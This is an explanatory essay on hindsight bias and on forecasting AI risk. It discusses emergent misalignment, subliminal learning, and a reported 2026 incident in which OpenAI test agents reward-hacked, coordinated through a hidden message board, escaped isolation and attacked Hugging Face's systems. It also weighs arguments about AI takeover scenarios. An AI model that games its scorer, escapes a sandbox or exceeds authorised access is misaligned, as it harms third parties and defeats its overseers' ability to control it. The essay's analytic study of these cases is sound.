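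Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested whether hindsight bias affects judgments about precautions. They played 76 Stanford students a half-hour recording about a new drawbridge in Duluth. Ice, debris or a drifting boat could jam under the bridge and flood the land upstream. For $100,000 a year, the city could prevent this by keeping an operator at the bridge all winter. A flood would do $1 million of damage, so the operator was worth hiring only if the chance of a preventable flood was above 10% a year.

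Twenty-five students heard the evidence as members of a planning committee, before anything had gone wrong. Nineteen of them (76%) decided against hiring the operator. The other 51 heard the same evidence as jurors, after the city had made that decision and a flood had damaged a bakery. Twenty-nine of them (57%) found the city negligent.

The judge had warned 25 of these jurors about hindsight and asked them to think of ways events could have gone differently. Fourteen of the 25 still found the city negligent, compared with 15 of the 26 who heard no warning, so the warning made practically no difference. Kamin and Rachlinski note that in studies where such advice worked, people had to state reasons for other outcomes, not just imagine those outcomes.

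A trial encourages people to look for someone to blame, which may explain some of the gap between the committee and the jury. The experiment also can't show which group judged the risk better, since people may underestimate a danger just because it hasn't happened yet. Here the committee's answer seems sounder, because the river had reached dangerous levels in only five of the previous 60 years, about 8%, and even then a flood would have required something to jam under the bridge.

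Hindsight bias could distort judgments of how well specialists anticipate what AI will do, in either direction. Critics may blame specialists for missing something nobody could reasonably have foreseen, while specialists may persuade themselves that they saw it coming. Predictions people wrote down beforehand are therefore much better evidence than what they recall.

### Four questions to ask about a surprise

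People can foresee part of an event and miss the rest. The flood in Duluth shows why it helps to ask four separate questions.

1. *Kind.* Had anyone predicted this kind of event? Yes, a city commission had warned of flooding.
2. *Mechanism.* Had anyone predicted how it would happen? Yes, an engineer had mentioned loose boats, and a loose barge caused the flood.
3. *Timing.* Had anyone predicted when it would happen? No.
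4. *Preparation.* Had anyone done something about it? No, the city had decided against the operator.

The city was unprepared for a flood that its own staff had described, and its decision may still have been reasonable. Here are the answers for three cases of unexpected AI behaviour:

| Case | Kind | Mechanism | Timing | Preparation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergent misalignment: a model trained to write unsafe code becomes malicious in general | Only in very general terms | No | No | Little |
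| Subliminal learning: a model picks up another model's traits from unrelated data | Partly | No | No | Little |
| The Hugging Face incident: AI agents break into another company's computers during a test | Mostly | Partly | Roughly | Partly |

These cases are well known because they surprised people. They can show how specialists fail to anticipate AI behaviour, but not how often.

### Emergent misalignment

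In early 2025, Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with a program and the reply contained code with an undisclosed security flaw. Their paper, *Emergent Misalignment*, reports that the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as one would expect.

When researchers asked the fine-tuned GPT-4o about subjects other than code, it unexpectedly wrote that AI should enslave humans, and it gave a bored user dangerous advice about old medicines. Such answers are misaligned, meaning that they conflict with what a model's developers and users want from it. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time to a selected set of eight questions unrelated to code, while the original GPT-4o gave none.

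The researchers then changed the training examples to find the cause. Models gave no misaligned answers when they were trained on secure code, or on the same insecure code with examples in which the user asked for it for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. The code alone therefore doesn't explain the effect, which seems to depend on the intention that the examples imply. A model trained to accept harmful requests behaved differently from the one trained on insecure code, so the insecure-code training hadn't simply removed GPT-4o's safety training.

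Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) write in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, a follow-up article in Nature, that the first results surprised even researchers in the field. People sometimes cite a survey of experts, conducted before the results were published, as proof of this surprise. However, neither the Nature article nor the original announcement gives the survey's size or the experts' answers, so the survey adds little to the researchers' own statement.

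Some safety researchers reply that they had foreseen the problem. They had argued for years that training would generalise in strange ways and that developers shouldn't expect to get the behaviour they wanted. This deserves some credit, because even a general warning justifies testing a model widely after any fine-tuning. But almost any odd result would have confirmed the warning. Many people who worried about misaligned AI had also imagined goals that humans would find alien, whereas this model's answers were villainous in a familiar, cartoonish way.

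Soon after the announcement, one reader wrote that the paper had been a surprise but that "with hindsight it seems obvious". Another suspected that the effect depended on safety training, which teaches a model a long list of things to avoid, and that learning to write bad code had reversed the whole list at once.

That explanation was plausible, but later experiments counted against it. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a base model, and it also became misaligned. A base model has learned only to continue text and has had no safety training. This one answered everything with code, so they had to ask their questions inside a programming task, and they therefore advise caution about the exact rates. Still, an explanation that seems obvious afterwards can fail when someone uses it to predict something new.

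The mechanism remains uncertain. One hypothesis is that the same features inside the network contribute to many kinds of harmful behaviour, so training that strengthens one of these features for code also strengthens it elsewhere. Betley and colleagues cite several studies that support this, including one that found a feature resembling a toxic character. Researchers were able to reduce the misalignment by suppressing such features, which is good evidence that the features contribute to it. However, this doesn't explain why the effect is much stronger with some models and datasets than with others.

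Earlier tests could easily have missed the problem. The misaligned answers were nearly absent in weaker OpenAI models and reached about 50% in the later GPT-4.1. Even in an affected model, a short test may find nothing. When one reader tried eight questions on a smaller open model that Betley and colleagues had fine-tuned, all the answers seemed harmless. They replied that only about 7% of the model's answers to questions in that format were misaligned, and recommended around 100 attempts per question. At a 7% rate, the chance of seeing no misaligned answers in eight attempts is 0.93⁸, or about 56%.

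Developers also screen training data for harmful material, but a search for praise of Nazis would not flag a file of code with hidden flaws. Once researchers knew about the effect, they found partial remedies fairly quickly. For example, further training on a modest number of harmless examples noticeably reduced it. The experiments themselves harmed nobody, as far as anyone has reported, so this surprise came early enough to be useful.

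### How large is the effect?

The 20% figure depends on which questions the researchers asked and which model scored the answers. They used GPT-4o to score each answer for harm. In *Emergent Misalignment Needs a Reproducible Judge*, a blogger tried to repeat a published measurement of about 21.5% by generating 400 new answers and having three models each score them. The models rated 9.85%, 5.75% and 0.5% of the answers as misaligned.

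Since the answers were the same each time, those three figures differ because of the marking. The blogger doesn't claim to know which judge is right. The judge that gave the lowest figure was a small model, and it may have missed misaligned answers that a person would notice. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* proposes new instructions for the judge and tests them on 48 questions that the original researchers had fixed in advance, so it doesn't rely on the eight selected ones.

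Others dispute whether the misalignment is broad. A commenter on Turner, Soligo and colleagues' *Model organisms for emergent misalignment* (2025) argued that the paper's models mostly gave bad advice after training on other bad advice, which would make the misalignment fairly narrow. The reply was that whether it counts as broad depends on how one defines "broad". The objection is somewhat persuasive for that study, but less so for the original one, where the training examples were code and the misaligned answers included opinions about enslaving humanity.

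These criticisms make 20% a poor estimate of how often such a model would misbehave in ordinary use. The result is still surprising, because the models trained on secure code gave no misaligned answers when scored by the same judge. A specialist who expected no effect outside coding would have been wrong even if the true rate were 5%.

### Subliminal learning

Betley and colleagues also produced misalignment with lists of numbers. They told a model to be evil, had it continue number sequences, and fine-tuned another model on the results. The lists contained numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666, so a careful reader might have suspected a problem. Later that year, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) showed in *Subliminal Learning* that a model can pass on a trait through numbers that contain no visible hint of it.

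Researchers instructed one copy of a model, the teacher, to love owls, and had it write lists of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a plain list and fine-tuned a second copy, the student, on what was left. Asked for its favourite animal, the student named the owl more than 60% of the time, up from about 12% before the fine-tuning. In another experiment the teacher was misaligned, and close to 10% of the student's answers were misaligned even though the researchers had filtered out numbers such as 666.

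The effect mostly disappeared when the teacher and student came from different original models. This suggests that the numbers don't contain a coded message about owls that any reader could learn to decipher.

Suppose a model has two adjustable numbers, called weights. Its output is the first weight times the first input, plus the second weight times the second input. The teacher and the student both start with weights of 1 and 1, and training the teacher to love owls changes its weights to 1.2 and 1.1. If the inputs are 3 and −1, the teacher's output is 2.5 and the student's is 2.

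To imitate the teacher, the student changes each weight by a small learning rate times the gap between their outputs times the matching input. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first weight rises by 0.1 × 0.5 × 3 = 0.15 to 1.15, and the second falls by 0.1 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.05 to 0.95. The second weight has moved away from the teacher's, but the distance between the two sets of weights has fallen from 0.22 to about 0.16.

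This works for other inputs too. If *d* is the change in the teacher's weights, *x* is the input and *η* is the learning rate, the student's weights change by *η*(*d*·*x*)*x*. The product of that change with *d* is

*η*(*d*·*x*)²,

which can't be negative. When the steps are small enough, imitating the teacher on any input at all can move the student towards the teacher but never away, even if the input has nothing to do with owls. Cloud and colleagues proved a similar result for real neural networks, provided that teacher and student start from the same weights and the step is very small. The proof doesn't cover the many steps of ordinary fine-tuning, so the experiments are still needed.

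The argument takes only a few lines, and specialists already had part of it. In 2015 Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues trained a small network to copy a larger one without showing it a single handwritten 3, and it still recognised most 3s. But the small network was trained on pictures of digits and on the probabilities that the larger one gave to every digit, including 3. Specialists would have had to make a considerable leap to infer from this that a preference for owls could pass through filtered lists of numbers.

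Subliminal learning matters in practice because companies often train cheaper models on the output of more capable ones. Owain Evans worked on both this study and the one on insecure code. Summarising an interview with him, Zershaaneh Qureshi points out that removing a teacher's visibly bad outputs may not be enough, because an unwanted trait could survive in patterns nobody can see, or stay hidden until something triggers it. A company that relied on filters was therefore unprepared, although it could have reduced the risk by building teacher and student on different original models. Cloud and colleagues demonstrated the effect in experiments designed to look for it, so how often it happens by accident is unknown.

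### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that runs a website where people share AI models and data. The test measured how well models could find and exploit software flaws, and OpenAI ran it without some of the safeguards in its public products. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without internet access. Instead, agents left each other messages on a shared internal service, found a way onto the internet, and attacked Hugging Face and some of OpenAI's own systems.

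METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had so much material that they relied heavily on AI to read it. They say the AI was often unreliable, so some of their more detailed findings may be wrong.

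Specialists had predicted several parts of this years earlier. The agents were trying to cheat on a test, an example of what researchers call reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a case from about a decade earlier, when a program playing a boat-racing game kept hitting the same targets for points instead of finishing the race. Some agents also collected passwords and access that might be useful later, much as the argument about instrumental goals predicts.

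People had also long doubted that isolation would contain a capable AI. In the early 2000s Yudkowsky played an imprisoned AI in a series of conversations and persuaded some of his human guards to let him out. He was right that an AI might get out, but the agents in 2026 did it by using software flaws rather than by persuading anyone, and no one at OpenAI approved what they were doing.

The cooperation between agents was harder to foresee. OpenAI had trained its models to work in teams when given a tool for it, and thinks they generalised from this to working together without permission. Agents with different tasks shared discoveries and divided up the work, and some risked their own test results to get information for the others. Other agents in the same test wrote that the attack was unethical and refused to join, so even someone who had watched one agent closely could have been wrong about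 what another would do.

METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. In its account, they had already found a way to produce the answers, but expected the scorer to reject any answer obtained by cheating. A person who imagines a student cheating in an exam would expect the agents to steal the answers and stop. OpenAI puts more weight on the search for solutions, but agrees that many agents continued for days after finding the right answer. The extra effort gained them nothing, because OpenAI's scorer didn't check how they had obtained the answer.

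OpenAI's technical report calls the incident the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation, and attributes it to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", namely impossible tasks, agents that kept trying for a very long time, and messages that led other agents astray. "Rare" is questionable, because 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any of OpenAI's models, and the test's creators had said that some might be impossible. OpenAI had also let the agents work for far longer than its public products allow.

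The number of agents made an unusual event more likely as well. METR reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of them. Suppose that only one agent in 1,000 would ever start a message board. If 10,000 agents run independently, the chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − 0.999^10,000,

which is more than 99.99%. The one in 1,000 is invented, but the calculation shows how a behaviour that is rare in a single agent can become almost certain in a large test.

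OpenAI was roughly right about when dangerous skills would emerge. It ran the test because it thought its models might be acquiring them, but it didn't expect the models to use them on a real company during the test. It had built a system that reads the models' written reasoning and raises an alarm about dangerous behaviour, but hadn't switched it on for these tests. OpenAI says the system's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be too favourable, because the company has since used its knowledge of the attack to improve its monitoring.

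Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool had already raised an alert on 27 June. Staff traced it to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network, and decided that the test didn't need to stop. Judging that decision fairly would require knowing how many similar alerts had turned out to be harmless and what the staff on duty knew about the agents that evening. Hindsight makes it easy to call the decision a blunder, just as it made it easy for the jurors to blame Duluth.

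The warning signs over the following days were easier to recognise at the time. By 5 July, agents had overloaded the shared service, and investigators had found that somebody or something had taken control of it. OpenAI made repairs and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. Another team had seen agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May, but the leaders handling the July problem didn't know about the board or understand its importance. OpenAI accepts that some of these signs should have led to an earlier response. People in the company had already seen the behaviour and didn't need to imagine it, but the company lacked a reliable way to get that information to those who could stop the test.

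## Whether the same psychology exaggerates the danger

Critics of AI warnings also appeal to evolved psychology, but to argue that people exaggerate the danger. They argue that people are quick to imagine hostile minds, dwell on unfamiliar dangers and believe vivid stories, so fear of a machine takeover is a false alarm. The smoke detector principle gives them some support, since it predicts that evolved fears will often be triggered when there is no danger. If the critics are right, warnings like Hawking's and Musk's could lead governments to prepare for an imaginary hazard and neglect real ones.

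### Unknown minds

People readily see intentions where there are none. In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed 34 students a short film of two triangles and a circle moving around a rectangle. All but one described the shapes as living things, usually people.

In *Irrational AI-nxiety* (Quillette, 2017), the evolutionary psychologist Edward Clint argues that people are also inclined to fear the minds they detect. Before there were courts and laws, strangers were often dangerous, so natural selection favoured people who feared unfamiliar footprints or an abandoned campsite. The fear should grow with the strangers' apparent power, so twenty sets of tracks are more alarming than one, and a sophisticated weapon more alarming than a fishing pole. On this account, people would fear an AI that could outthink everybody more than they would fear any human stranger.

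Clint points to stories about aliens and ghosts to show that this wariness extends beyond humans. Fictional aliens cross light years to take what human conquerors would want. In almost every ghost story, an ordinary person becomes a determined psychopath after death, even if his memory and speech are unchanged.

These examples come from stories, not experiments. Heider and Simmel's students saw intentions in the shapes, but that doesn't mean they would have feared the shapes. Treating an AI as human can also make people trust it too much, as when participants gave every problem to an AI with a name. And fear of AI differs from fear of ghosts because AI agents exist and have broken into companies' computers.

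Clint also argues that intelligence doesn't cause aggression. A panda, for example, is far more intelligent than a wasp but less likely to attack. He expects engineers to give AI whatever temperament they choose, much as breeders did with dogs, because he thinks a desire for conquest doesn't appear by accident. Emergent misalignment is evidence against this, since GPT-4o began to write hostile answers that nobody had trained it to give.

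A neurologist who replied to Clint in Quillette's *Rational AI-nxiety* (2017) agreed with him about AI takeovers but feared that relying on AI would weaken people's memory and concentration. Someone can therefore dismiss one fear of AI as a bias and still hold another.

The psychologist Iris Berent offers a different explanation in *The real reason we're afraid of robots* (Los Angeles Times, 2020). People intuitively separate objects, which move only when something pushes them, from agents, which have minds and move themselves. A machine that seems to think fits neither category. Berent suggests that people respond by imagining an immaterial mind inside it, and then mistake their unease for a threat. She cites Frankenstein's monster and the golem, a clay servant of Jewish legend that rebelled, as evidence that the fear is older than computers.

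But her modern examples of thinking machines are Siri and the Roomba vacuum cleaner, and hardly anyone is afraid of a Roomba. Her theory alone doesn't explain why people fear only certain machines. An obvious possibility is that people fear machines that could do more harm, which wouldn't be a bias.

### Intelligence and dominance

The best-known version of the charge comes from Steven Pinker, the psychologist whom Musk criticised in 2018. In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* (2015), he wrote that stories of AI disaster project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. He defines intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, an ability that doesn't supply the goal itself. He argues that people want to beat their rivals because their intelligence evolved through natural selection, a competitive process that engineered systems haven't gone through. He finds it telling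 that few people who predict such disasters imagine an AI developing "along female lines", able to solve problems but with no wish to dominate.

Many people who worry about AI would agree. Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky also worked, wrote in the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* that scenarios in which an AI wakes up and turns malicious are too anthropomorphic. Like Hawking in his anthill example, he worried that an AI could cause harm as a side effect of pursuing some other goal, which Pinker's objection doesn't address.

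Pinker answers in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* that fears of such side effects are "self-refuting" because they assume people gifted enough to design an all-powerful AI but foolish enough to give it control of the universe without testing it. They also assume, he says, that the AI would be brilliant enough to rewire brains but too stupid to understand a simple instruction.

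His point about the AI's stupidity conflicts with his own distinction between intelligence and goals. If being smart isn't the same as wanting something, an AI could understand exactly what its owners meant and still pursue whatever its training rewarded. According to METR, the agents that attacked Hugging Face expected cheating to be rejected and cheated anyway.

His point about human foolishness is better, since companies do test their systems, but its strength depends on how careful they are. Pinker now seems less confident about that. In September 2026, the Chinese news report *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程* (IT之家) said he had admitted that he underestimated language models and didn't expect companies to release products so recklessly. It also lists dangers he takes seriously, including bioterrorism, cyberattacks and AI agents without proper restraints. But in *An Open Letter to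 Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) still calls most of the doom scenarios "preposterous".

He also thinks that people imagine intelligence as a magic potion that can solve any problem if the dose is large enough, whereas real systems are good at some things and bad at others, and have to learn about the world by observing it and experimenting. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who helped write AI 2027, disputes this in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*. He says his argument requires only that each generation of models be more intelligent than the last in the ordinary sense of the word, and cites a study in which a single general factor explained about 80% of the variation in models' test scores. He also lists occasions in 2019, 2022 and 2023 when, by Alexander's account, Pinker doubted that models would get much better.

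That record is a reason to distrust Pinker's forecasts of slow progress, but not his point about experiments. An AI that designs a drug in a second still has to wait months to learn whether patients recover.

### Dread and the unknown

People could also fear AI too much without imagining that it has a mind. In *Perception of Risk*, a 1987 article in *Science*, Paul Slovic described why people fear some hazards more than you would expect from their death tolls. Volunteers had rated many hazards on a range of qualities, and two factors accounted for much of the pattern in their ratings. One was *dread*, which people feel about hazards that seem uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal and unfair in whom they harm. The other was how *unknown* a hazard is, meaning how new, hard to observe, poorly understood and slow to show its effects. The more people dreaded a hazard, the more strictly they wanted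 the government to regulate it.

Nuclear power scored high on both factors. College students and members of the League of Women Voters ranked it the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while experts put it 20th. The experts' judgments followed yearly deaths much more closely.

Superintelligence fits both descriptions. If people judge it as they judged nuclear power, they will fear it far more than they would based on its death toll, which is zero so far.

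But past deaths are a poor guide to a hazard whose worst outcome could happen only once. If a hazard really is uncontrollable and potentially catastrophic, those are good reasons to worry about it. Slovic thought the public's view contained wisdom as well as error, because people care about things that yearly death counts leave out. Novelty is a weaker reason for fear, since a new technology may turn out to be either safer or more dangerous than people expect.

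Slovic's results also seem to conflict with Gilbert's essay. Gilbert would expect people to ignore a remote hazard that has no villain, while Slovic's factors suggest that an unfamiliar hazard with delayed effects will frighten them. Both could be right, because Slovic's volunteers rated hazards they were shown, whereas Gilbert was writing about what people notice and pay for without prompting.

### Detailed stories and separate routes

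*Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026) quotes an ending of AI 2027 in which an AI releases a dozen biological weapons, lets them quietly infect almost everyone, triggers them with a chemical spray and sends drones after the survivors. Each detail makes the story more vivid but less probable, because an AI could destroy humanity without a spray.

People often judge a more detailed story to be more likely, a mistake called the conjunction fallacy. Yudkowsky describes an experiment by Tversky and Daniel Kahneman with professional analysts at a forecasting congress in 1982. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would both invade Poland and suspend relations with the United States. The second group gave significantly higher probabilities,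 even though a suspension of relations together with an invasion can't be more likely than a suspension with or without one.

No analyst contradicted himself, since each saw only one of the questions. But people also make the mistake when they can compare the options. In another experiment, 125 students chose one of three colour sequences and won $25 if it appeared in 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red. Most (65%) chose green-red-green-red-red-red over red-green-red-red-red. The shorter sequence is the longer one without its first green, so it appears whenever the longer one does.

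Pinker made a related argument in 2015 about an evil genius who builds robots for mass murder. The villain would have to be brilliant and murderous, recruit loyal and competent helpers, and avoid detection, betrayal and bad luck. If a plot depends on five such conditions, each with a 20% chance of being met, its chance of success is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%.

That is the chance for one plot, however. If 1,000 groups tried independently, the chance that at least one would succeed is

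1 − (1 − 0.00032)^1000 ≈ 27%.

A long chain of events is improbable, but a danger that can come about in many separate ways may be probable. Yudkowsky notes that people tend to overestimate the chance that seven events, each with a probability of 90%, will all happen, which is only about 48% if the events are independent. They also tend to underestimate the chance that at least one of seven independent events, each with a probability of 10%, will happen, which is about 52%.

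Advanced AI could cause a catastrophe by pursuing a harmful goal, helping a terrorist, or malfunctioning. An article in The Conversation on Hawking's warnings suggested that science fiction and industry hype had overcome better judgement, but it also described how an AI in charge of American nuclear missiles could mistake a reactor accident for a Soviet attack and end humanity by launching them. According to Pinker, Alexander puts the chance that AI will cause human extinction at between one in five and one in three. That estimate covers more than the ending with the spray, so showing that this ending is far-fetched hardly lowers it.

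However, adding more routes to a takeover can raise its overall probability only so far. Pinker argues that a hostile AI would remain "an impotent brain in a vat" unless people gave it control of factories and power supplies. If every route requires that control, a takeover can't be more likely than people giving an AI that control. For example, if there is a 5% chance that they will, the chance of a takeover is at most 5%, however many routes somebody lists.

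A reassuring argument can also depend on too many details. Yudkowsky gives the example of someone who says that nanotechnology is safe because a UN commission will develop it first and keep it from spreading until a perfect defence is ready. The reassurance holds only if every part of this happens.

Neither side of the AI debate relies on long chains of premises much more than the other. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to break down the arguments of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast into premises. Pessimistic conclusions had 5.85 premises on average and optimistic ones 5.47. If an argument needed every premise and each had an independent 90% chance of being true, it would hold about 54% of the time with 5.85 premises and 56% with 5.47. Individual speakers differed more. The AI researcher Yann LeCun gave three parallel arguments that catastrophic risks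 are manageable, so his conclusion could still stand if one failed. Yampolskiy's case that nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligence was a single chain.

It can be hard to tell whether a vivid story makes people worry too much or a vague one makes them worry too little. Yudkowsky describes a study in which business students about to travel to Bangkok said how much they would pay for insurance against terrorism. One group offered an average of $17.19 to cover the flight home, another $13.90 for the flights in both directions, and a third $7.44 for the entire trip. These prices can't all be sensible, because the entire trip includes the flight home. The first group may have offered too much, or the third too little.

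### Films and company hype

Films could mislead people about AI in the same way, by making certain disasters easy to picture. This may distort which dangers people worry about more than how much they worry. Yudkowsky cites the security expert Bruce Schneier, who complained that the US government was taking resources from emergency services that could respond to any disaster in order to protect particular targets against "movie-plot scenarios" of terrorism.

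Other sceptics blame AI companies for the fear. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, calls the idea that AI could destroy humanity a story imposed by the AI industry. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replies with a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics with no company affiliation. Over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, and 72% wanted safety research to have a higher priority. These results make a marketing plot an unlikely explanation for researchers' worries. But researchers could still share a bias from other sources, such as films, whether they work in universities or companies.

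The percentages may also look more reliable than they are. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* that such figures "launder vague intuitions and fears" because people trust a number more than a description. They are right that no tested method produces these estimates, but that includes low estimates such as the superforecasters' 0.38%, so it is no reason to prefer low estimates to high ones.

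Some sceptics of AI hype still take the warnings seriously. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, warning that AI could kill everyone. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* quotes Marcus, a prominent critic of the industry, as saying that Coxon exaggerated what AI was likely to do soon. But Marcus thought Coxon's account of dangerous thinking inside two leading laboratories was plausible.

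### Earlier false alarms

Sceptics often point out that earlier predictions of disaster failed. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, describes fear of AI as the latest in a series of panics and says the earlier ones all proved wrong. In 1964 a magazine announced an age of famine, and a few years later writers thought the earth couldn't sustain 4 billion people. It now has about 8 billion. Lemire's *Fear Is Not an Argument* (2026) calls the claim that AI might soon kill everyone "vague and unfalsifiable" and brings up the year-2000 bug, a flaw in software that stored years as two digits.

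Anyone can make a list of false alarms by leaving out the warnings that came true, such as those about asbestos. A warning can also look false because people acted on it. Before 2000, programmers spent years correcting how software handled dates, and people still disagree about how much of that work was necessary.

Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined the matter more systematically in a chapter that the European Environment Agency published in 2013. They collected 88 cases that other writers had described as false alarms about health or the environment, and found that only four were cases in which regulators had acted against a danger that wasn't there:

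- the American mass vaccination against swine flu in 1976
- restrictions on saccharin, an artificial sweetener
- restrictions on food irradiation
- the response to southern corn leaf blight, a crop disease

Most of the others were real risks, remained scientifically unsettled, or had never led to regulation.

Hansen and Tickner's review is good evidence that people call warnings false too readily, but it gives no probability that warnings about AI are correct. They counted only four of the 88 cases as false alarms, which doesn't show that 95% of all warnings are correct, because they examined only cases that somebody had already called false alarms. They also didn't count a baseless warning as a false alarm if regulators had ignored it, and they left the unsettled cases open. Someone less sympathetic to precaution might have classified some cases differently. Scientists could also study saccharin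 in rats and in people who had eaten it for years, which isn't possible with superintelligence.

### What the public fears

If people were prone to panic about AI, surveys should show widespread alarm. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, half of American adults said they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. Only 10% were more excited than concerned. Concern rose while many people were trying chatbots for the first time, so unfamiliarity alone can't explain it. But many people who are uneasy about AI when asked don't see it as a priority. Very few name technology as the country's most important problem, fewer than participants in AI Digest's survey had expected.

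What people read about AI affects how much they fear it. In 2025 the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published three experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Some participants read news headlines presenting AI as a catastrophic threat, and others read about its immediate harms or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about it, but participants were still much more concerned about immediate harms, such as biased decisions.

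Berent, like many critics, fears that attention to AI takeovers will distract people from more pressing problems. Hoes and Gilardi tested this and found that the catastrophic headlines didn't reduce concern about immediate harms. But their experiments measured what people said shortly after reading a few headlines. Legislators have limited time, so a bill on superintelligence could delay one on biased software even if voters care about both.

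### Telling overreaction from underreaction

If everyone who feared AI did so only because of an inherited distrust of strangers, the number of frightened people would be no evidence of danger. The danger could still be real, just as a room can be at 30 degrees when its thermometer is stuck at that reading. Arguments about the danger would still need an answer. Berent accepts that her theory doesn't prove a robot rebellion impossible.

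Each side can also attribute the other's view to a bias. Someone who thinks the public is too frightened can blame memorable films, while someone who thinks it is too calm can blame the lack of any extinction in living memory. The list of biases can't show who is right without a measure of the danger or of how strongly people ought to react.

One way to test whether people overreact to AI is to compare it with other hazards. Researchers could ask people how much they would pay to prevent a one-in-1,000 chance of 10,000 deaths, telling one group that the cause would be an AI system and another that it would be a dam. If the AI group offered more, people would be overreacting to AI by their own standards, and if it offered less, they would be underreacting. The result could depend on whether the AI scenario involved killer robots or a gradual loss of control.

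That experiment would measure people's consistency but not how large the danger is. Koçak and colleagues found that LeCun and Yampolskiy agree about what AI can do now and that extinction would be unacceptable. The two men disagree about how fast AI will become more capable and whether people could recover from its failures. Evidence on those two points would be more useful than another diagnosis of either man's psychology.

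Incidents involving AI agents could provide some evidence of whether people overreact or underreact to the danger. Before the next generation of agents is released, worried and unworried specialists could record predictions of how far an escaped agent will get before anyone notices, how long it will take to stop, and how much damage it will do. If the worried specialists kept predicting more damage than occurred, that would suggest overreaction. If even they kept predicting too little, that would suggest underreaction. This test wouldn't work for a takeover that came without smaller failures first, so Lemire's complaint about unfalsifiable claims is fair for that scenario.

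## Methods that make up for the limits of intuition

Humanity may be able to foresee what AI will do even if human brains are badly adapted to the task. Nobody can see or feel X-rays, but radiographers work with them safely for decades because their exposure is measured and limited. They wear badges that record their dose, regulators limit how much a worker may receive in a year, and employers act on the readings.

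Wilhelm Röntgen announced his discovery of X-rays at the end of 1895, and doctors were reporting burns within months, but scientists didn't set up an international committee on radiation protection until 1928. They learned what to measure from injuries to patients and colleagues. People could learn about some AI hazards in the same way, but a superintelligence might leave no time to learn from earlier victims, so methods for anticipating that hazard would have to work before anyone was hurt.

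### Imagining what could go wrong

In a premortem, a team imagines that its plan has already failed and writes down the reasons. The psychologist Gary Klein popularised the method in a 2007 article. He cited 1989 research by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington on "prospective hindsight", which he said "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%".

Collins points out in *The premortem* that the 1989 result was weaker than that. People who imagined that an event had certainly happened gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who considered that it might happen. The researchers counted the reasons but didn't assess their quality, so if a team thinks of 13 reasons instead of ten, the extra three may all be useless. The mistake has spread, and *Multi-method approaches to develop and refine a tobacco cessation workflow*, a health study, repeats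 it.

Collins describes a later experiment in which 178 students assessed a plan for a lockdown during a flu outbreak. A premortem lowered confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing its pros and cons did, which is an improvement only if the students had been too confident. After students suggested solutions, confidence also rose more in the premortem group than in the other groups, so a premortem could falsely reassure a team whose solutions are poor.

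The best evidence comes from an experiment with 101 experienced managers and engineers, which Collins also describes. Teams of four to six had 45 minutes to find risks in a plan to add a new kind of fuse to a torpedo. The scenario came from a real project whose planners had missed some serious risks. Judges found that teams using a premortem identified more risks that were both creative and plausible than brainstorming teams did, and more often found the ones the real planners had missed. There were only about 20 teams, but finding risks that planners miss is close to what AI developers would want from the method.

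Other ways of thinking about failure may work as well as a premortem. In Peabody's *Improving Planning* (2017), army cadets committed fewer fouls in field exercises they had planned with a premortem than in those they had planned with a standard military method. But in a second experiment, people who did a premortem produced no more reasons or solutions than people who imagined a worst case. Working alone or in a group also seems to make little difference. Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, found that group and individual premortems changed students' confidence about equally, though only 43 students took part.

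Thinking of a reason for failure doesn't make people act on it. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) reports studies with 2,345 participants, who predicted sports results, set health goals or solved word puzzles. Those who did a premortem, in which they imagined having failed and explained why, became less confident. But they tended to blame things outside their control, such as bad luck, and were no more likely to do anything to improve their results. An AI company's staff might similarly think of hackers and bad luck before they think of their own decision to skip a test.

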